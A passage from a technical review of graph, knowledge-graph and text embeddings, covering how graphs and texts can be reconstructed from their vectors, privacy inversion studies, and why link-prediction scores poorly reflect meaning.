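Multiplying the vectors together gives an approximate copy of the table. The first of the two inversion algorithms then undoes the logarithm and solves algebraically for the graph whose random walks would produce the resulting ratios. If the embedding keeps every dimension, this can recover the original graph exactly. Truncating the embedding introduces errors into the table, and these carry over to the reconstructed graph.

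The second algorithm searches for a graph whose random-walk table matches the one from the embedding. It starts with tentative links, each a number between 0 and 1, and calculates the table they would produce. A gradient-based optimiser adjusts the links to shrink the difference between the two tables. At the end, the algorithm turns each tentative link into a definite link or a gap.

Both algorithms look for a graph whose embedding is very similar to the original graph's. They don't try to match the original graph directly, since someone who has only the embedding can't see it. Chanpuriya and colleagues found such graphs, which may or may not resemble the original.

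### What an error of 1 means

To compare two graphs, write each as a table $A$ with a 1 for every linked pair and a 0 for every other pair. The relative error is

$$\frac{\lVert \tilde A - A \rVert_F}{\lVert A \rVert_F}$$

where $\tilde A$ is the rebuilt table and $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Suppose that both graphs have $m$ links and that the rebuilt one contains a share $p$ of the original links. Then $m(1-p)$ links are missing and equally many are wrong. Each link appears twice in the table, once per direction, so $4m(1-p)$ entries differ, while the original has $2m$ ones. The error is therefore

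$$\sqrt{\frac{4m(1-p)}{2m}} = \sqrt{2(1-p)}$$

| Share of links recovered | Relative error |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.41 |
| 50% | 1.00 |
| 75% | 0.71 |
| 90% | 0.45 |
| 99% | 0.14 |
| 100% | 0 |

The scale is easy to misread. An error of 1 means that half the links are right, and an error of 0.14 means that 1% of them are wrong, not 14%. The formula works only when the rebuilt graph has as many links as the original. A graph with no links also scores exactly 1, even though it recovers none of the original links.

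### What survived

The rebuilt graphs often lost specific links and, when the embedding was small, triangle counts. They preserved average path lengths and communities (groups of nodes with many links among themselves) much better. Communities were sometimes more distinct in the rebuilt graph than in the original.

Node classification, in which a simple classifier predicts a label such as a paper's subject from its vector, also worked about as well with the rebuilt graphs as with the originals. This is not very surprising, because the classifier's only input is the embedding, and the algorithms selected the rebuilt graph for having an embedding close to the original one. The result does show that a classifier can do well on these networks without information about exactly which nodes are linked.

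Without types and directions, the rewired copy of the family is the chain Dan, Ben, Ada, Cleo, Oslo. It has the same average path length as the original (2 steps) and the same number of triangles (none), but only two of its four links are right, so its relative error is 1.

Some tests only ask for statistics of this kind. *Inference Attacks Against Graph Neural Networks* (2021) tries to rebuild a whole graph from a single vector, but aims only for a graph with similar statistics, such as how many links nodes have and how often their neighbours are linked to each other. The rewired family would therefore pass this test.

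### Different graphs, nearly the same embedding

A hypothetical company has two departments of 500 people, and each person works with about 20 people in their own department and two in the other. If all the working relationships were reassigned at random, keeping those two averages, only about 4% of the links within departments would be the same as before. But the split into two departments, which is the strongest pattern in the random-walk table, would hardly change. A small embedding that keeps only this pattern can't distinguish the original network from the reassigned one. More dimensions add finer patterns, which is why the links come back as $k$ approaches the number of nodes.

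Sixteen dimensions can be enough to hold a real network. According to *How Low Can You Go?* (Nakis, Holm and colleagues, 2025), the two-vector method from the dispute about triangles reproduced every link in Cora and Citeseer with that many. That method fits its vectors to the links, whereas the DeepWalk variant keeps the strongest patterns in the walks. Much of the loss at this size must therefore come from which information the method keeps.

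Nakis and colleagues fitted vectors to the links using a model in which two nodes share a link if their points lie within a fixed radius of each other. They prove that this never takes more dimensions than a dot product. As with TransE, it can save at most two. A graph of ten separate communities, for example, needs one dimension with distances and three with the dot product. The distance model also makes checking faster, because a program can look up the points within the radius without comparing every pair. This let them confirm exact reconstructions of networks with up to a million nodes.

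Ordinary embeddings can also reveal more than their owners intend. In *Spectral Embeddings Leak Graph Topology*, Nguyen-Cong, Hy and Dinh (2026) studied vectors made from the eigenvectors of a graph's Laplacian, a matrix built from the graph's links and the number of links per node. In their setting, several parties share such vectors for small, overlapping neighbourhoods but keep the links private. An eavesdropper has to rebuild each neighbourhood and then fit the pieces together, although each piece may be rotated or mirrored.

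They define successful recovery by the same relative error as above, and prove that, under an assumption about gaps between the eigenvalues, recovery is feasible once the parties share enough eigenvectors. Their practical method starts with the most reliable pieces and leaves the graph in several large, disconnected parts when there isn't enough evidence to join them. It had the best F1 score, which combines missing and false links in one number, on seven of nine datasets. When they added noise to protect privacy, it still reached 75% of its original score. But exact recovery of a whole graph remains unusual. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Model Inversion Attacks*, a survey of methods for extracting training data, note that attacks usually recover some relations or a subset of the data.

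### Graphs with types and directions

The networks in *DeepWalking Backwards* are undirected and have only one kind of link, so the test can't show whether embeddings preserve relation types or direction.

Few studies rebuild a typed, directed graph from trained embeddings. *Model-independent methods for embedding directed networks into Euclidean and hyperbolic spaces* (2022) includes reconstruction tests on directed graphs, but only with one type of link. *Beyond Homophily* (2026), which reviews attacks on graph neural networks, mentions an extension to graphs with several types of node and link.

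The clearest example for knowledge graphs comes from research on privacy. In a system called FedE, several clients each train embeddings on their own triples and send only the entity vectors to a shared server. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Federated Learning on Knowledge Graphs via Privacy-preserving Relation Embedding Aggregation*, asked what a dishonest server could learn. They split FB15k-237 among three clients, trained TransE embeddings, and attacked in three steps:

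1. One client secretly gives the server its entity and relation vectors together with their names.
2. The server compares each of another client's entity vectors with the named ones and adopts the name of the closest.
3. For a pair of entities, the server subtracts the subject's vector from the object's. In TransE, the result should be close to the relation's vector, so the server picks the relation type whose vector is most similar.

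The results depended on how many of its named vectors the first client gave away:

| Named vectors given to the server | Entities identified | Triples rebuilt |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 29% | 6% |
| 50% | 48% | 20% |
| 100% | 97% | 74% |

Most of the failures in the first two rows come from unidentified entities. With 50% of the vectors, the server should have identified both entities in about 23% of the triples (0.48 × 0.48), if the two identifications are independent, and it rebuilt 20%. In all three rows, by the same calculation, it found the right relation type for 70% to 85% of the pairs it had identified. TransE vectors therefore hold a good deal of information about relation types and their direction, since swapping the two entities reverses the step.

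But 74% is the share of true triples that the server found, and it doesn't reflect how many false ones the server produced. The published algorithm assumes that every pair of entities is linked and assigns each pair a relation type, with no step for deciding that a pair is unlinked. Each client holds more than 13,000 entities, which form over 170 million ordered pairs, but only about 100,000 triples. Followed literally, the algorithm would produce more than a thousand false triples for each true one.

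The attack also depends on the clients' vectors sharing a coordinate system. Zhang and colleagues built an alternative system in which clients share relation vectors but keep entity vectors private. Even when they gave the server the other clients' entity vectors without names, it rebuilt only 0.35% of one client's triples and 0.22% of the other's. Each client had trained its entity vectors separately, so one client's vector for an entity was little help in recognising another client's vector for the same entity.

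*On Large-scale Evaluation of Embedding Models for Knowledge Graph Completion* (2025) tested how well TransE, DistMult, ComplEx and RotatE could supply missing links and reject false triples. When the false triples contained an entity of the wrong type, such as a city in place of a child, the models classified 77% to 95% of triples correctly. When the false entity had the right type, accuracy fell to between 54% and 62%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

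These errors would ruin a reconstruction. In its better result on the harder test, ComplEx accepted 60% of the true triples and, judging by its precision, about a third of the false ones. A family tree of 1,000 people has almost a million possible parent links, of which at most 2,000 are true. At that rate, the rebuilt tree would contain over 300,000 false parent links. Trained models of this kind are still far from giving every triple the correct sign, which is the second of the three goals that Badreddine and colleagues distinguish.

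### Vectors designed for taking apart

An alternative is to use a reversible encoding. *FoGE* (Chytas, Chakraborty and Singh, 2025) packs a whole graph into one vector without any training. It assigns each node a random vector with $d$ entries. In high dimensions, random vectors are almost perpendicular, so the dot product of two different ones is close to 0.

To record a link, FoGE binds the two node vectors by circular convolution:

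$$(a \otimes b)_k = \sum_{i} a_i\, b_{k-i}$$

The index wraps around at the end, so the result again has $d$ entries. After a Fourier transform, the same operation simply multiplies the vectors entry by entry, much as RotatE does. The bound vector resembles neither of its parts. FoGE then adds up the bound vectors of all links. For the family, this gives

$$g = \text{Ada} \otimes \text{Ben} + \text{Ben} \otimes \text{Cleo} + \text{Ada} \otimes \text{Dan} + \text{Cleo} \otimes \text{Oslo}$$

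To find Ada's neighbours, bind $g$ with the inverse of Ada's vector. This cancels Ada in the first and third terms:

$$\text{Ada}^{-1} \otimes g = \text{Ben} + \text{Dan} + \text{noise}$$

The noise comes from the two links that don't involve Ada. The dot product of this result with Ben's or Dan's vector is close to 1, and with Cleo's or Oslo's it is close to 0. Repeating this for every node recovers the graph. FoGE adds a term that stores the number of nodes, so that reconstruction tests only the vectors of nodes in the graph.

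Binding gives the same result in either order, so this version loses the direction of each link. It also has no relation types. One could add both by giving each entity separate vectors as subject and object, and binding in a third vector for the relation type. But Chytas and colleagues didn't test FoGE on a knowledge graph. They also warn that binding many vectors together may be unstable, so they use a different formula for links that join more than two nodes.

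They call the representation lossless, but in practice this depends on the number of dimensions. With 4,096 dimensions, they could separate right from wrong answers perfectly for up to 100 bound pairs, but the two began to overlap at 200 to 300 pairs. A rough calculation explains why. With $n$ pairs in the sum and $d$ dimensions, the cosine similarity between the recovered vector and the right answer is about $1/\sqrt{n}$, while wrong answers typically score within $1/\sqrt{d}$ of zero, which is 0.016 here. The right answer scores about 0.1 with 100 pairs but only 0.058 with 300. With hundreds of wrong candidates, a few will by chance score three or four times the typical 0.016, about as high as the right answer does with 300 pairs.

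That is about 41 numbers per link, plus the node vectors needed for unbinding. A plain list needs two numbers per link. If capacity grows in proportion to $d$, a graph of 5,000 links would need a vector with about 200,000 entries.

Chytas and colleagues recovered less from these vectors when they passed them to Llama 2, a language model from 2023, through a small trained adapter. The model was right 74% of the time about whether a particular link existed, and it gave the right number of links for 45% of the graphs. Unbinding uses the node vectors and the known rule for building the graph vectors, while the adapter had to learn a translation from examples.

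### Do neighbours in text space share a link?

Many systems embed the names or descriptions of entities with a text model that was not trained on the graph. *COMPASS* (Oh, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such vectors reflect the links in four biomedical knowledge graphs. It removed some links and checked whether the second entity in each removed link was among the ten nearest neighbours of the first, using 768-dimensional vectors.

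| Graph | Entities | Links | Removed links found in the top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PrimeKG | 54,000 | 298,000 | 1–2% |
| HIPPIE | 17,000 | 190,000 | 1–2% |
| PharmKG | 43,000 | 91,000 | 1–2% |
| Gene Ontology | 44,000 | 44,000 | about 50% |

Even 1% is far better than chance, since ten random picks from 17,000 entities would include the right one 0.06% of the time. The number of links per entity also matters. Proteins in HIPPIE, a protein interaction network, have about 22 partners on average, so a list of ten can't include them all. But PharmKG averages only about four links per entity, and its results were no better.

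The wording of the entries probably explains much of the difference. The Gene Ontology is largely a hierarchy of biological terms, and a term's name often contains the name of the broader term above it, as "positive regulation of cell growth" contains "regulation of cell growth". A drug and the protein it acts on rarely have similar names.

The test looks only at nearest neighbours, which ignore the type and direction of a relation, so a low score doesn't show that the vectors lack the information. A low score does matter for search engines that rely on distance. Oh and colleagues divided each collection of facts into 16 parts and searched only two for each question. On the three graphs with low scores, grouping facts by their links in the graph raised the share of relevant facts found by 10 to 19 percentage points over grouping them by vector distance. On the Gene Ontology, the gain was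 5 points.

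## Why can embeddings that predict links well do badly on meaning?

Link prediction is the standard test for knowledge graph embeddings, and researchers often treat a good score as a sign that the vectors capture what the entities mean. *Are Embedded Potatoes Still Vegetables?* (Cheng, Schlichtkrull and Emerson, 2023) checked this with WordNet. The model that predicted links best was almost the worst at judging which words have similar meanings, and the worst link predictor was the best at it.

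### Six models of WordNet

The study trained TransE, DistMult and four other models on WN18RR, whose 40,943 entities are word meanings. MuRP is similar to MuRE but works in hyperbolic space, where trees fit more easily. KBGAT and rGAT are graph neural networks, which compute each entity's vector from the vectors of its neighbours. FuncE, which the team adapted from an undergraduate thesis, uses one score function for "is a" relations, another for synonym-like relations and a third for the rest.

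Four further tests used only the entity vectors, without the relation vectors or the score function:

- **Word similarity:** how well the angles between word vectors agree with people's ratings of how alike the words are (1 is perfect agreement).
- **Analogies:** questions such as "man is to king as woman is to what?", answered by adding and subtracting vectors. The score is the share with the right answer in the top ten.
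- **Part-of-speech tagging:** labelling each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb and so on.
- **Name tagging:** finding the names of people, places and organisations in a text.

For the two tagging tasks, the team trained a one-layer classifier on the vectors. WordNet has a separate entry for each meaning of a word, so they averaged the vectors of all its meanings.

| Model | Link prediction (MRR) | Word similarity | Analogies | Part of speech | Names (F1) |
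|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FuncE | 0.26 | 0.51 | 35% | 77% | 55% |
| TransE | 0.34 | 0.49 | 32% | 77% | 49% |
| DistMult | 0.42 | 0.29 | 12% | 67% | 48% |
| KBGAT | 0.44 | 0.45 | 32% | 76% | 49% |
| MuRP | 0.49 | 0.38 | 31% | 68% | 44% |
| rGAT | 0.50 | 0.29 | 13% | 72% | 31% |

Across these six models, the correlation between MRR and word similarity is −0.75. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.97 to +0.16, so the true correlation could be zero. Leaving out FuncE, the team's own model, weakens the measured correlation to −0.61. With Hits@10 in place of MRR, the correlation is only −0.36 for similarity and −0.14 for analogies.

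The table is weak evidence that embeddings that predict links better do worse on meaning. It more strongly supports the claim that MRR is a poor guide to meaning, since these results would be unlikely if the two had a strong positive correlation. DistMult and KBGAT, for example, have almost the same MRR but score 0.29 and 0.45 on similarity.

Another experiment by Cheng and colleagues is stronger evidence because it changed only one component. They kept rGAT's neural network but replaced its score function with TransE's. MRR fell from 0.50 to 0.22, while word similarity rose from 0.29 to 0.47 and name tagging from 31% to 49%. The same swap in KBGAT cut MRR from 0.44 to 0.26 but left the similarity and analogy scores exactly the same. This suggests that both versions of KBGAT had the same entity vectors and differed only in the score function applied to them.

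The weaker models still scored poorly when trained on more of WordNet. With 112,195 word meanings, TransE's similarity score rose to 0.58, but DistMult's stayed at 0.28. Methods that aren't trained to predict links don't necessarily produce better vectors. Wnet2vec, which derives its vectors from the paths between words, did worse than all six models on part-of-speech and name tagging.

### A potato is a vegetable

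WordNet lists a potato as a solanaceous vegetable (one from the nightshade family), and a solanaceous vegetable as a vegetable. It doesn't directly list a potato as a vegetable, because anyone who understands "is a" can work that out.

An embedding model is trained as if the omitted triple were false. Training needs false triples for contrast, and the usual way to make one is to replace an entity in a true triple with another. The result counts as false unless it is in the graph, so (potato, is a, vegetable) counts as false just as (potato, is a, planet) does. If the procedure picks replacements at random from 40,943 entities, the vegetable triple may come up only once or twice, or never. But some procedures compare the right answer with every other entity, and these penalise the vegetable triple each time.

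Link prediction scoring also penalizes a model for ranking a more general term above the expected answer. If the expected answer is "solanaceous vegetable" and the model ranks "vegetable" first, its reciprocal rank for that query is at most 0.5.

Cheng and colleagues tested whether models could find a concept's more distant ancestors. The table shows how often the right ancestor came first:

| Steps up | TransE | DistMult | MuRP | FuncE |
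|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 84% | 83% | 86% |
| 2 | 2% | 10% | 10% | 77% |
| 3 | 1% | 4% | 4% | 48% |
| 4 | 1% | 0.4% | 2% | 10% |

TransE would struggle here even without the penalty, because one "is a" step can't lead to both the parent and the grandparent unless the step is zero. FuncE avoids this by treating each concept as a ball with a centre $v$ and a radius $b$. Concept $f$ includes concept $g$ if

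$$b_f - b_g - \lVert v_f - v_g \rVert \ge 0$$

which means that the ball of $g$ lies inside the ball of $f$. Suppose the centres are on a line, with "potato" at 0 (radius 1), "solanaceous vegetable" at 1 (radius 3) and "vegetable" at 3 (radius 6). The two listed facts each score 1. The unlisted fact that a potato is a vegetable scores 6 − 1 − 3 = 2, without any training on it. A ball inside a second ball that is inside a third must also be inside the third.

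FuncE had the lowest MRR of the six models, and part of the reason may be that it ranks true but unlisted ancestors highly.

The vectors for "potato" and its ancestors also show that the result depends on how the vectors are read. In TransE, the cosine similarity to "potato" falls steadily on the way up, from 0.78 for "solanaceous vegetable" to 0.55 for "vegetable", 0.27 for "produce" and 0.17 for "food". In DistMult, the same four values are 0.00, 0.64, −0.32 and 0.46, and the signs keep alternating further up. This is probably because DistMult's vector for "is a" has many negative entries. A concept and its parent then score well if their entries have opposite signs, so the sign flips at each step up and returns after two. DistMult's score function can recover the parent link from these vectors, but someone who compared them by cosine similarity would conclude that "potato" and "produce"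 are barely related.

### The right kind of answer

An entity's type, such as person or city, is a simpler aspect of meaning. In *Do Embeddings Actually Capture Knowledge Graph Semantics?*, Jain, Kalo and colleagues (2021) trained classifiers to predict types from entity vectors. They tested six embedding methods, including TransE, DistMult and ComplEx, on the graphs FB15k-237 and YAGO3-10. YAGO3-10 has 123,181 entities and was built mainly from Wikipedia.

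The classifiers easily separated people, organisations, bodies of water and products. They did worse at telling artists from politicians and scientists, and worse still at telling physicists from chemists and biologists. For types of scientist in YAGO3-10, the F1 score fell below 20%. Clustering algorithms, which group the vectors without labels, did worse than the classifiers overall.

Much of this is due to the graph. People of every profession have a birthplace and a citizenship, and YAGO3-10 has hardly any relations that only physicists or only chemists take part in, so it contains little information that a vector could preserve about the difference between them. To check for this, Jain and colleagues also ran SDType, a method without embeddings that guesses an entity's type from the relations it takes part in. On the finest types, SDType did about as well as the embeddings. Training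 vectors gained little over counting relations, but the comparison doesn't show that the vectors lost much of the information in the graph.

Types also matter for predictions. The query (Cleo, lives in, ?) should return places, even if the first one isn't Oslo. Hubert, Brun and colleagues (2023), in *Sem@K*, measure this as the share of the top $K$ answers that have a type the relation allows, averaged over all queries. If the top three answers are Oslo, Bergen and Ben, Sem@3 for this query is 2/3. The table gives their results for versions of YAGO3 and FB15k-237 with entity types:

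| Model | MRR, YAGO3 | Sem@10, YAGO3 | MRR, FB15k-237 | Sem@10, FB15k-237 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransE | 0.18 | 0.99 | 0.27 | 0.95 |
| R-GCN | 0.12 | 0.99 | 0.24 | 0.95 |
| ConvE | 0.49 | 0.91 | 0.31 | 0.96 |
| CompGCN | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.99 |

On YAGO3, ConvE, a neural model, had by far the best MRR but the most answers of the wrong type. TransE rarely found the right entity, but its answers were nearly always of the right type. On FB15k-237, ComplEx had about the same MRR as TransE, but 24% of its top ten answers had the wrong type, compared with 5% for TransE. CompGCN, a graph neural network, did well on both measures, so a high MRR doesn't have to come with many type errors.

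Hubert and colleagues also tracked the scores during training. DistMult and ComplEx reached their best Sem@K within a few passes through the data. After that, MRR kept rising while Sem@K fell, steeply in some cases. TransE's Sem@K stayed nearly level. Since researchers usually stop training when MRR peaks, they may choose a version of the model that gives more nonsensical answers than an earlier version.

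In *Behavioral Testing of Knowledge Graph Embedding Models*, Ben Rim, Lawrence and colleagues (2021) were more positive about types. They counted an answer as correct if it had the same type as the right entity, and every model they could test this way reached an MRR of at least 0.6 on FB15k-237. But people make up 34% of the entities in that graph, so a random ranking would average about 0.56 on queries where the right answer is a person.

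*On Large-scale Evaluation of Embedding Models for Knowledge Graph Completion* (2025) also found that models had little trouble with coarse types and struggled mainly with false triples whose entities had the right type.

### Reverse links in the test data

Some early link prediction scores were high because the test answers were in the training data in another form. Suppose a graph lists both (Ada, parent of, Ben) and (Ben, child of, Ada). If a random split puts the first in the test set and the second in the training set, a model only has to learn that "child of" is the reverse of "parent of". Even DistMult, which can't represent direction, can easily predict the test answer by giving both relations the same vector.

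The two standard benchmarks of the time, FB15K and WN18, had many such pairs. Their successors, FB15k-237 and WN18RR, leave out the inverse relations. Ruffinelli (2023), in the dissertation *Knowledge Graph Embeddings: Link Prediction and Beyond*, gives the MRR of the same models on all four:

| Model | FB15K | FB15k-237 | WN18 | WN18RR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransE | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.72 | 0.22 |
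| DistMult | 0.66 | 0.27 | 0.79 | 0.43 |
| ComplEx | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| RuleN | 0.81 | 0.26 | 0.95 | – |

RuleN, which uses no vectors, looks for rules such as "if $x$ is a child of $y$, then $y$ is a parent of $x$". It beat every embedding model on the leaky benchmarks. ComplEx was 0.20 ahead of TransE on FB15k but 0.01 behind on FB15k-237, so its lead on FB15k came largely from handling reversed links better. That is a real ability, but it isn't what people thought the score measured.

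Jain and colleagues report that, besides reversed links, Akrami and colleagues (2020) found relations that link every possible subject to every possible object, as if a graph listed every city with all twelve months. Such links are trivial to predict. Removing these relations and the redundant ones considerably lowered embedding models' scores.

Some shortcuts still work on the corrected benchmarks. In WN18, 88% of the test triples for the symmetric relation "derivationally related form" (as between "decide" and "decision") also appear in the training data with the two words swapped. WN18RR keeps this relation, which may help explain why DistMult does so much better there than TransE.

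### Testing one ability at a time

An average over all test triples can hide large differences between models. Ben Rim and colleagues therefore tested symmetry separately, using ten symmetric relations in FB15k-237, such as spouse and sibling. They tested six models on facts from the training data, on the reverse of such facts, and on facts that were new in both directions.

ComplEx came fifth out of six on the ordinary test set but first on the symmetric facts that were new in both directions. RotatE was very good at recalling training facts and much worse at the rest. LineaRE and HAKE, two models from 2020, tied for the best ordinary score, but LineaRE was far better at completing a pair when it had seen one direction, while HAKE was better on entirely new pairs. Someone who wants to fill in missing marriages, which are symmetric facts, would therefore choose a different model from someone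 who goes by the average score.

The fourth test shows that targeted tests can easily mislead too, because a model can pass it without representing the direction of a relation. The test reverses a one-way fact from the training data and checks that the original subject doesn't rank near the top. All six models did well, including DistMult, which always gives a triple and its reverse the same score. DistMult probably did well because other entities outranked the original subject. For example, if the fact is that a certain film is a comedy, the reversed query is for the genre of "comedy". DistMult gives a high score to every comedy it learned from the training data, so the film ends up far down the list.

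Portisch and Paulheim found a similar problem in *The RDF2vec Family of Knowledge Graph Embedding Methods* and built a control for it. They tested whether classifiers could recognise twelve kinds of pattern from an entity's vector, such as whether the entity has a certain relation at all, has it to a particular entity, or has it at least twice. They used twelve variants of RDF2vec, a relative of DeepWalk that includes relation types in its random walks, and seven other embeddings. Half of the examples fit the pattern, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

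On DBpedia, a graph extracted from Wikipedia, every embedding did better than guessing on every pattern. But patterns in real graphs overlap. One task was to recognise people who play for a basketball team. Of these people, 95.6% have a listed playing position, compared with 13.6% of the comparison group. A classifier that only detected whether someone has a listed position would be right 91% of the time without any information about basketball.

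To remove such overlaps, Portisch and Paulheim generated an artificial graph with the same kinds of pattern. The table compares two patterns: a relation to one particular entity (playing for the Lakers) and a relation to any entity of a given type (playing for a basketball team).

| Embedding | Particular entity, artificial | Any entity of a type, DBpedia | Any entity of a type, artificial |
|---|---|---|---|
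| TransE | 98% | 99% | 62% |
| DistMult | 100% | 93% | 57% |
| ComplEx | 100% | 97% | 52% |
| RotatE | 96% | 85% | 51% |

The vectors stored individual links almost perfectly. Recognising that a link leads to something of a certain type takes two facts, such as which team a player belongs to and what type of team it is, and most classifiers could barely do this once the shortcuts were removed. Some of the drop may have other causes, since the artificial test used smaller training sets and half as many dimensions. But under the same conditions, scores for links to particular entities were still near-perfect.

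### Is link prediction the wrong test?

One could reply that link prediction was never meant to measure meaning. Hubert and colleagues cite a 2018 argument by Paulheim that embeddings are not meant to preserve a graph's semantics, in which case low similarity scores are not a failure. Cheng and colleagues accept part of this. They consider link prediction a natural task for Freebase, where many facts are missing, but not for WordNet, whose editors aim for complete lists of relations.

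The reply depends on the assumption that link prediction at least measures how well a model can fill in a graph. The usual queries always have a right answer. Ruffinelli tested the assumption by instead having each model choose the 100 most plausible new pairs for each relation from all possible pairs, as someone adding facts to the graph might do.

| Model | Usual Hits@10, WN18 | Pairs, Hits@100, WN18 | Usual Hits@10, FB15k-237 | Pairs, Hits@100, FB15k-237 |
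|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistMult | 94% | 10% | 43% | 4% |
| TransE | 91% | 32% | 47% | 18% |
| ComplEx | 95% | 90% | 44% | 17% |
| RuleN | 96% | 97% | 42% | 16% |

On WN18, the models get similar results on the usual score but very different results on the new one, though the two kinds of score aren't directly comparable. For the "is a" relation, 99 of ComplEx's top 100 pairs were in the test set, compared with none of DistMult's.

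Some of the apparent errors were true facts that WordNet leaves unstated, such as that a potato is a vegetable. Counting these as correct raised TransE's total for "is a" from 5 to 33, still far behind ComplEx. Other errors were pairs of the wrong type. On FB15k-237, filtering these out raised DistMult's score from 4% to 18% and ComplEx's from 17% to 22%. Newer training methods raised ComplEx's score on that graph only slightly, from 17% to 19%. The usual test is therefore a poor guide even to the task its defenders have in mind.

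A better defence is that the training objective is at fault, and that other objectives would preserve more. Ruffinelli trained models on several tasks at once, adding questions about other structures in the graph, such as which entities neighbour a given one or can be the subject of a relation. These models captured more about the graph than models with standard training. Ruffinelli then used both kinds of vector as input for other tasks, across 35 datasets. The additional training tasks helped in most cases, but adding still more often brought no further gain, and link prediction scores were again a poor guide to how useful the vectors would be. This supports the defence only in part, since vectors that hold more of the graph aren't always more useful.

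The RDF2vec variants suggest why no single objective is best for every task. One variant records only the entities along each walk, and another records only the relation types around the starting entity. The first was the best of all 19 embeddings at ranking how closely entities are related (its rank correlation with human judgments was 0.83). The second was better than the other variants at judging which documents are similar, a task where it helps to tell athletes from politicians. But on analogies between capitals and countries, such as "Athens is to Greece as Oslo is to what?", a version of the second variant got 1% right, compared with 96% for ordinary RDF2vec. That version's vectors can record that Oslo is a capital, but not which country it is the capital of.

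## If a text can be recovered from its embedding, are its facts preserved?

A text embedding represents a whole text as a single vector, whereas a knowledge graph embedding has separate vectors for entities and relation types. Anyone who can rebuild the exact text from that single vector can read every fact the text states, including who did what to whom. But most programs that use text embeddings compare the vectors by cosine similarity instead of rebuilding the text, and this comparison can miss facts that another method would recover.

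### Guessing, embedding and correcting

In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023) recovered texts from their embeddings with a method called Vec2Text. Like the graph inversion in *DeepWalking Backwards*, it looks for an input whose embedding matches the given one. A trained language model first guesses a text from the vector. The method then embeds this guess, and a second trained model uses the difference between the two vectors to propose a better text. After many rounds, Vec2Text recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly.

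Seputis and Langerak (2025), in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, repeated the experiment with the original trained models and got 94%. Their results show how the text improves from round to round:

| Stage | Token F1 | Texts exactly right | Cosine similarity to the original vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| First guess | 67% | 0% | 0.91 |
| 1 correction | 79% | 1% | 0.94 |
| 50 corrections | 96% | 59% | 0.99 |
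| 50 corrections, several candidates kept | 99% | 94% | 0.99 |

Token F1 measures how many tokens two texts share, regardless of order. The first guesses recovered about two thirds of the tokens and no text in full, yet their vectors were already close to the original vectors. The exact wording therefore depends on small differences between vectors.

When Seputis and Langerak rounded the vectors to store each entry with only 8 bits, search quality barely changed on five document collections, but text recovery got worse on all five. On one of them, the BLEU score, which measures shared runs of words on a scale from 0 to 100, fell from 59 to 19.

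Lack of space doesn't explain this drop. A rounded vector with 768 entries has 6,144 bits, while 32 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 need only about 480 bits. Seputis and Langerak point out that a decoder trained on rounded vectors might recover some of the lost detail.

### Longer texts and unfamiliar subjects

Exact recovery fell to 8% with texts of about 81 tokens and a different embedding model, OpenAI's ada-002. Token F1 was still 84%, but that score doesn't show which facts survived. A recovered text can have nearly all the right words and still lack a "not" or have two names swapped.

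A low recovery rate doesn't prove that the vector lacks the information. Morris and colleagues recovered 61% of 32-token web passages from ada-002 vectors, using a decoder trained on texts of that length. Seputis and Langerak didn't have that decoder and recovered only 5% with one trained on texts of up to 128 tokens. The embedding model and the type of text were the same, so most of the gap must come from the decoder.

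Text can also be harder to recover when its subject is unfamiliar. The longer decoder worked best on web passages close to 128 tokens, but its BLEU score was only 8 to 15 on news and scientific texts of that length. The loss was smaller at around 73 tokens. Seputis and Langerak measured BLEU scores of 58 on web passages and 55 on texts about climate, although the original study had found a wider gap, with scores of 60 and 45.

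Newer methods avoid training a decoder for each embedding model. In *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2025) used a general language model to propose texts and kept those whose embeddings were closest to the target. For 32-token web passages, token F1 was between 50% and 60%, so this method recovers the gist more than the wording.

One example is an email whose writer is printing something and is excited about a picture making money. The recovered version was "Congratulations St Lucie printing. yes my picture making the money so exciting now!!!" The place and the topic are right, but it is no longer clear who is printing. GPT-4 judged that more than 80% of the recovered emails revealed something about the original, but that is a much easier test than getting the facts right.

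*Zero2Text* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) also used a general language model, and tested it on web passages and medical texts. With one of OpenAI's newer embedding models, word overlap with the original (ROUGE-1) was 38% for web passages and 36% for medical texts, so the method did almost as well on the specialised subject but was far from exact on either. It scored well above Vec2Text, but Kim and colleagues had trained their copy of Vec2Text on only 1,000 examples, compared with 5 million for the original.

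### Close together but still different

Two sentences can have almost the same vector and both be recoverable. Suppose that the embedding of "Ada is the mother of Ben" is $c + 0.1p$. Here $c$ depends on the words, $p$ depends on who is whose mother, and both are vectors of length 1 at right angles to each other. "Ben is the mother of Ada" has the same words but the opposite direction, so its embedding is $c - 0.1p$. The cosine similarity of the two is

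$$\frac{1 - 0.01}{1 + 0.01} \approx 0.98$$

The dot product with $p$ is 0.1 for the first sentence and −0.1 for the second, so a readout that uses it can always distinguish the two.

A true paraphrase, "Ben's mum is called Ada", has different wording, which adds a third component, $0.3q$, at right angles to the others. Its vector is $c + 0.1p + 0.3q$, and its cosine similarity to the first sentence is only 0.96. A search for the sentence closest to "Ada is the mother of Ben" would therefore return the false sentence before the paraphrase, even though all three vectors encode which person is the mother.

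Real embeddings have something like the component $c$. Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings*, found that sentence embeddings correlate with lists of the concepts the sentences mention, such as a location or a film genre. To the extent that an embedding is only a sum of concept vectors, swapping two roles in the sentence leaves the embedding unchanged.

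There is also evidence for a component like $p$, at least for negation. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) examined a model that embeds images and captions in the same space. Putting "not" before a concept moved the text vector by 31% of its length, and the shifts for different concepts pointed in similar directions (average cosine similarity 0.62). If the vector's length stays the same, a shift of this size leaves a cosine similarity of about 0.95 between the original and negated vectors, so negation is present in the vector but has little effect on comparisons of whole vectors.

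### Tests with swapped roles and negation

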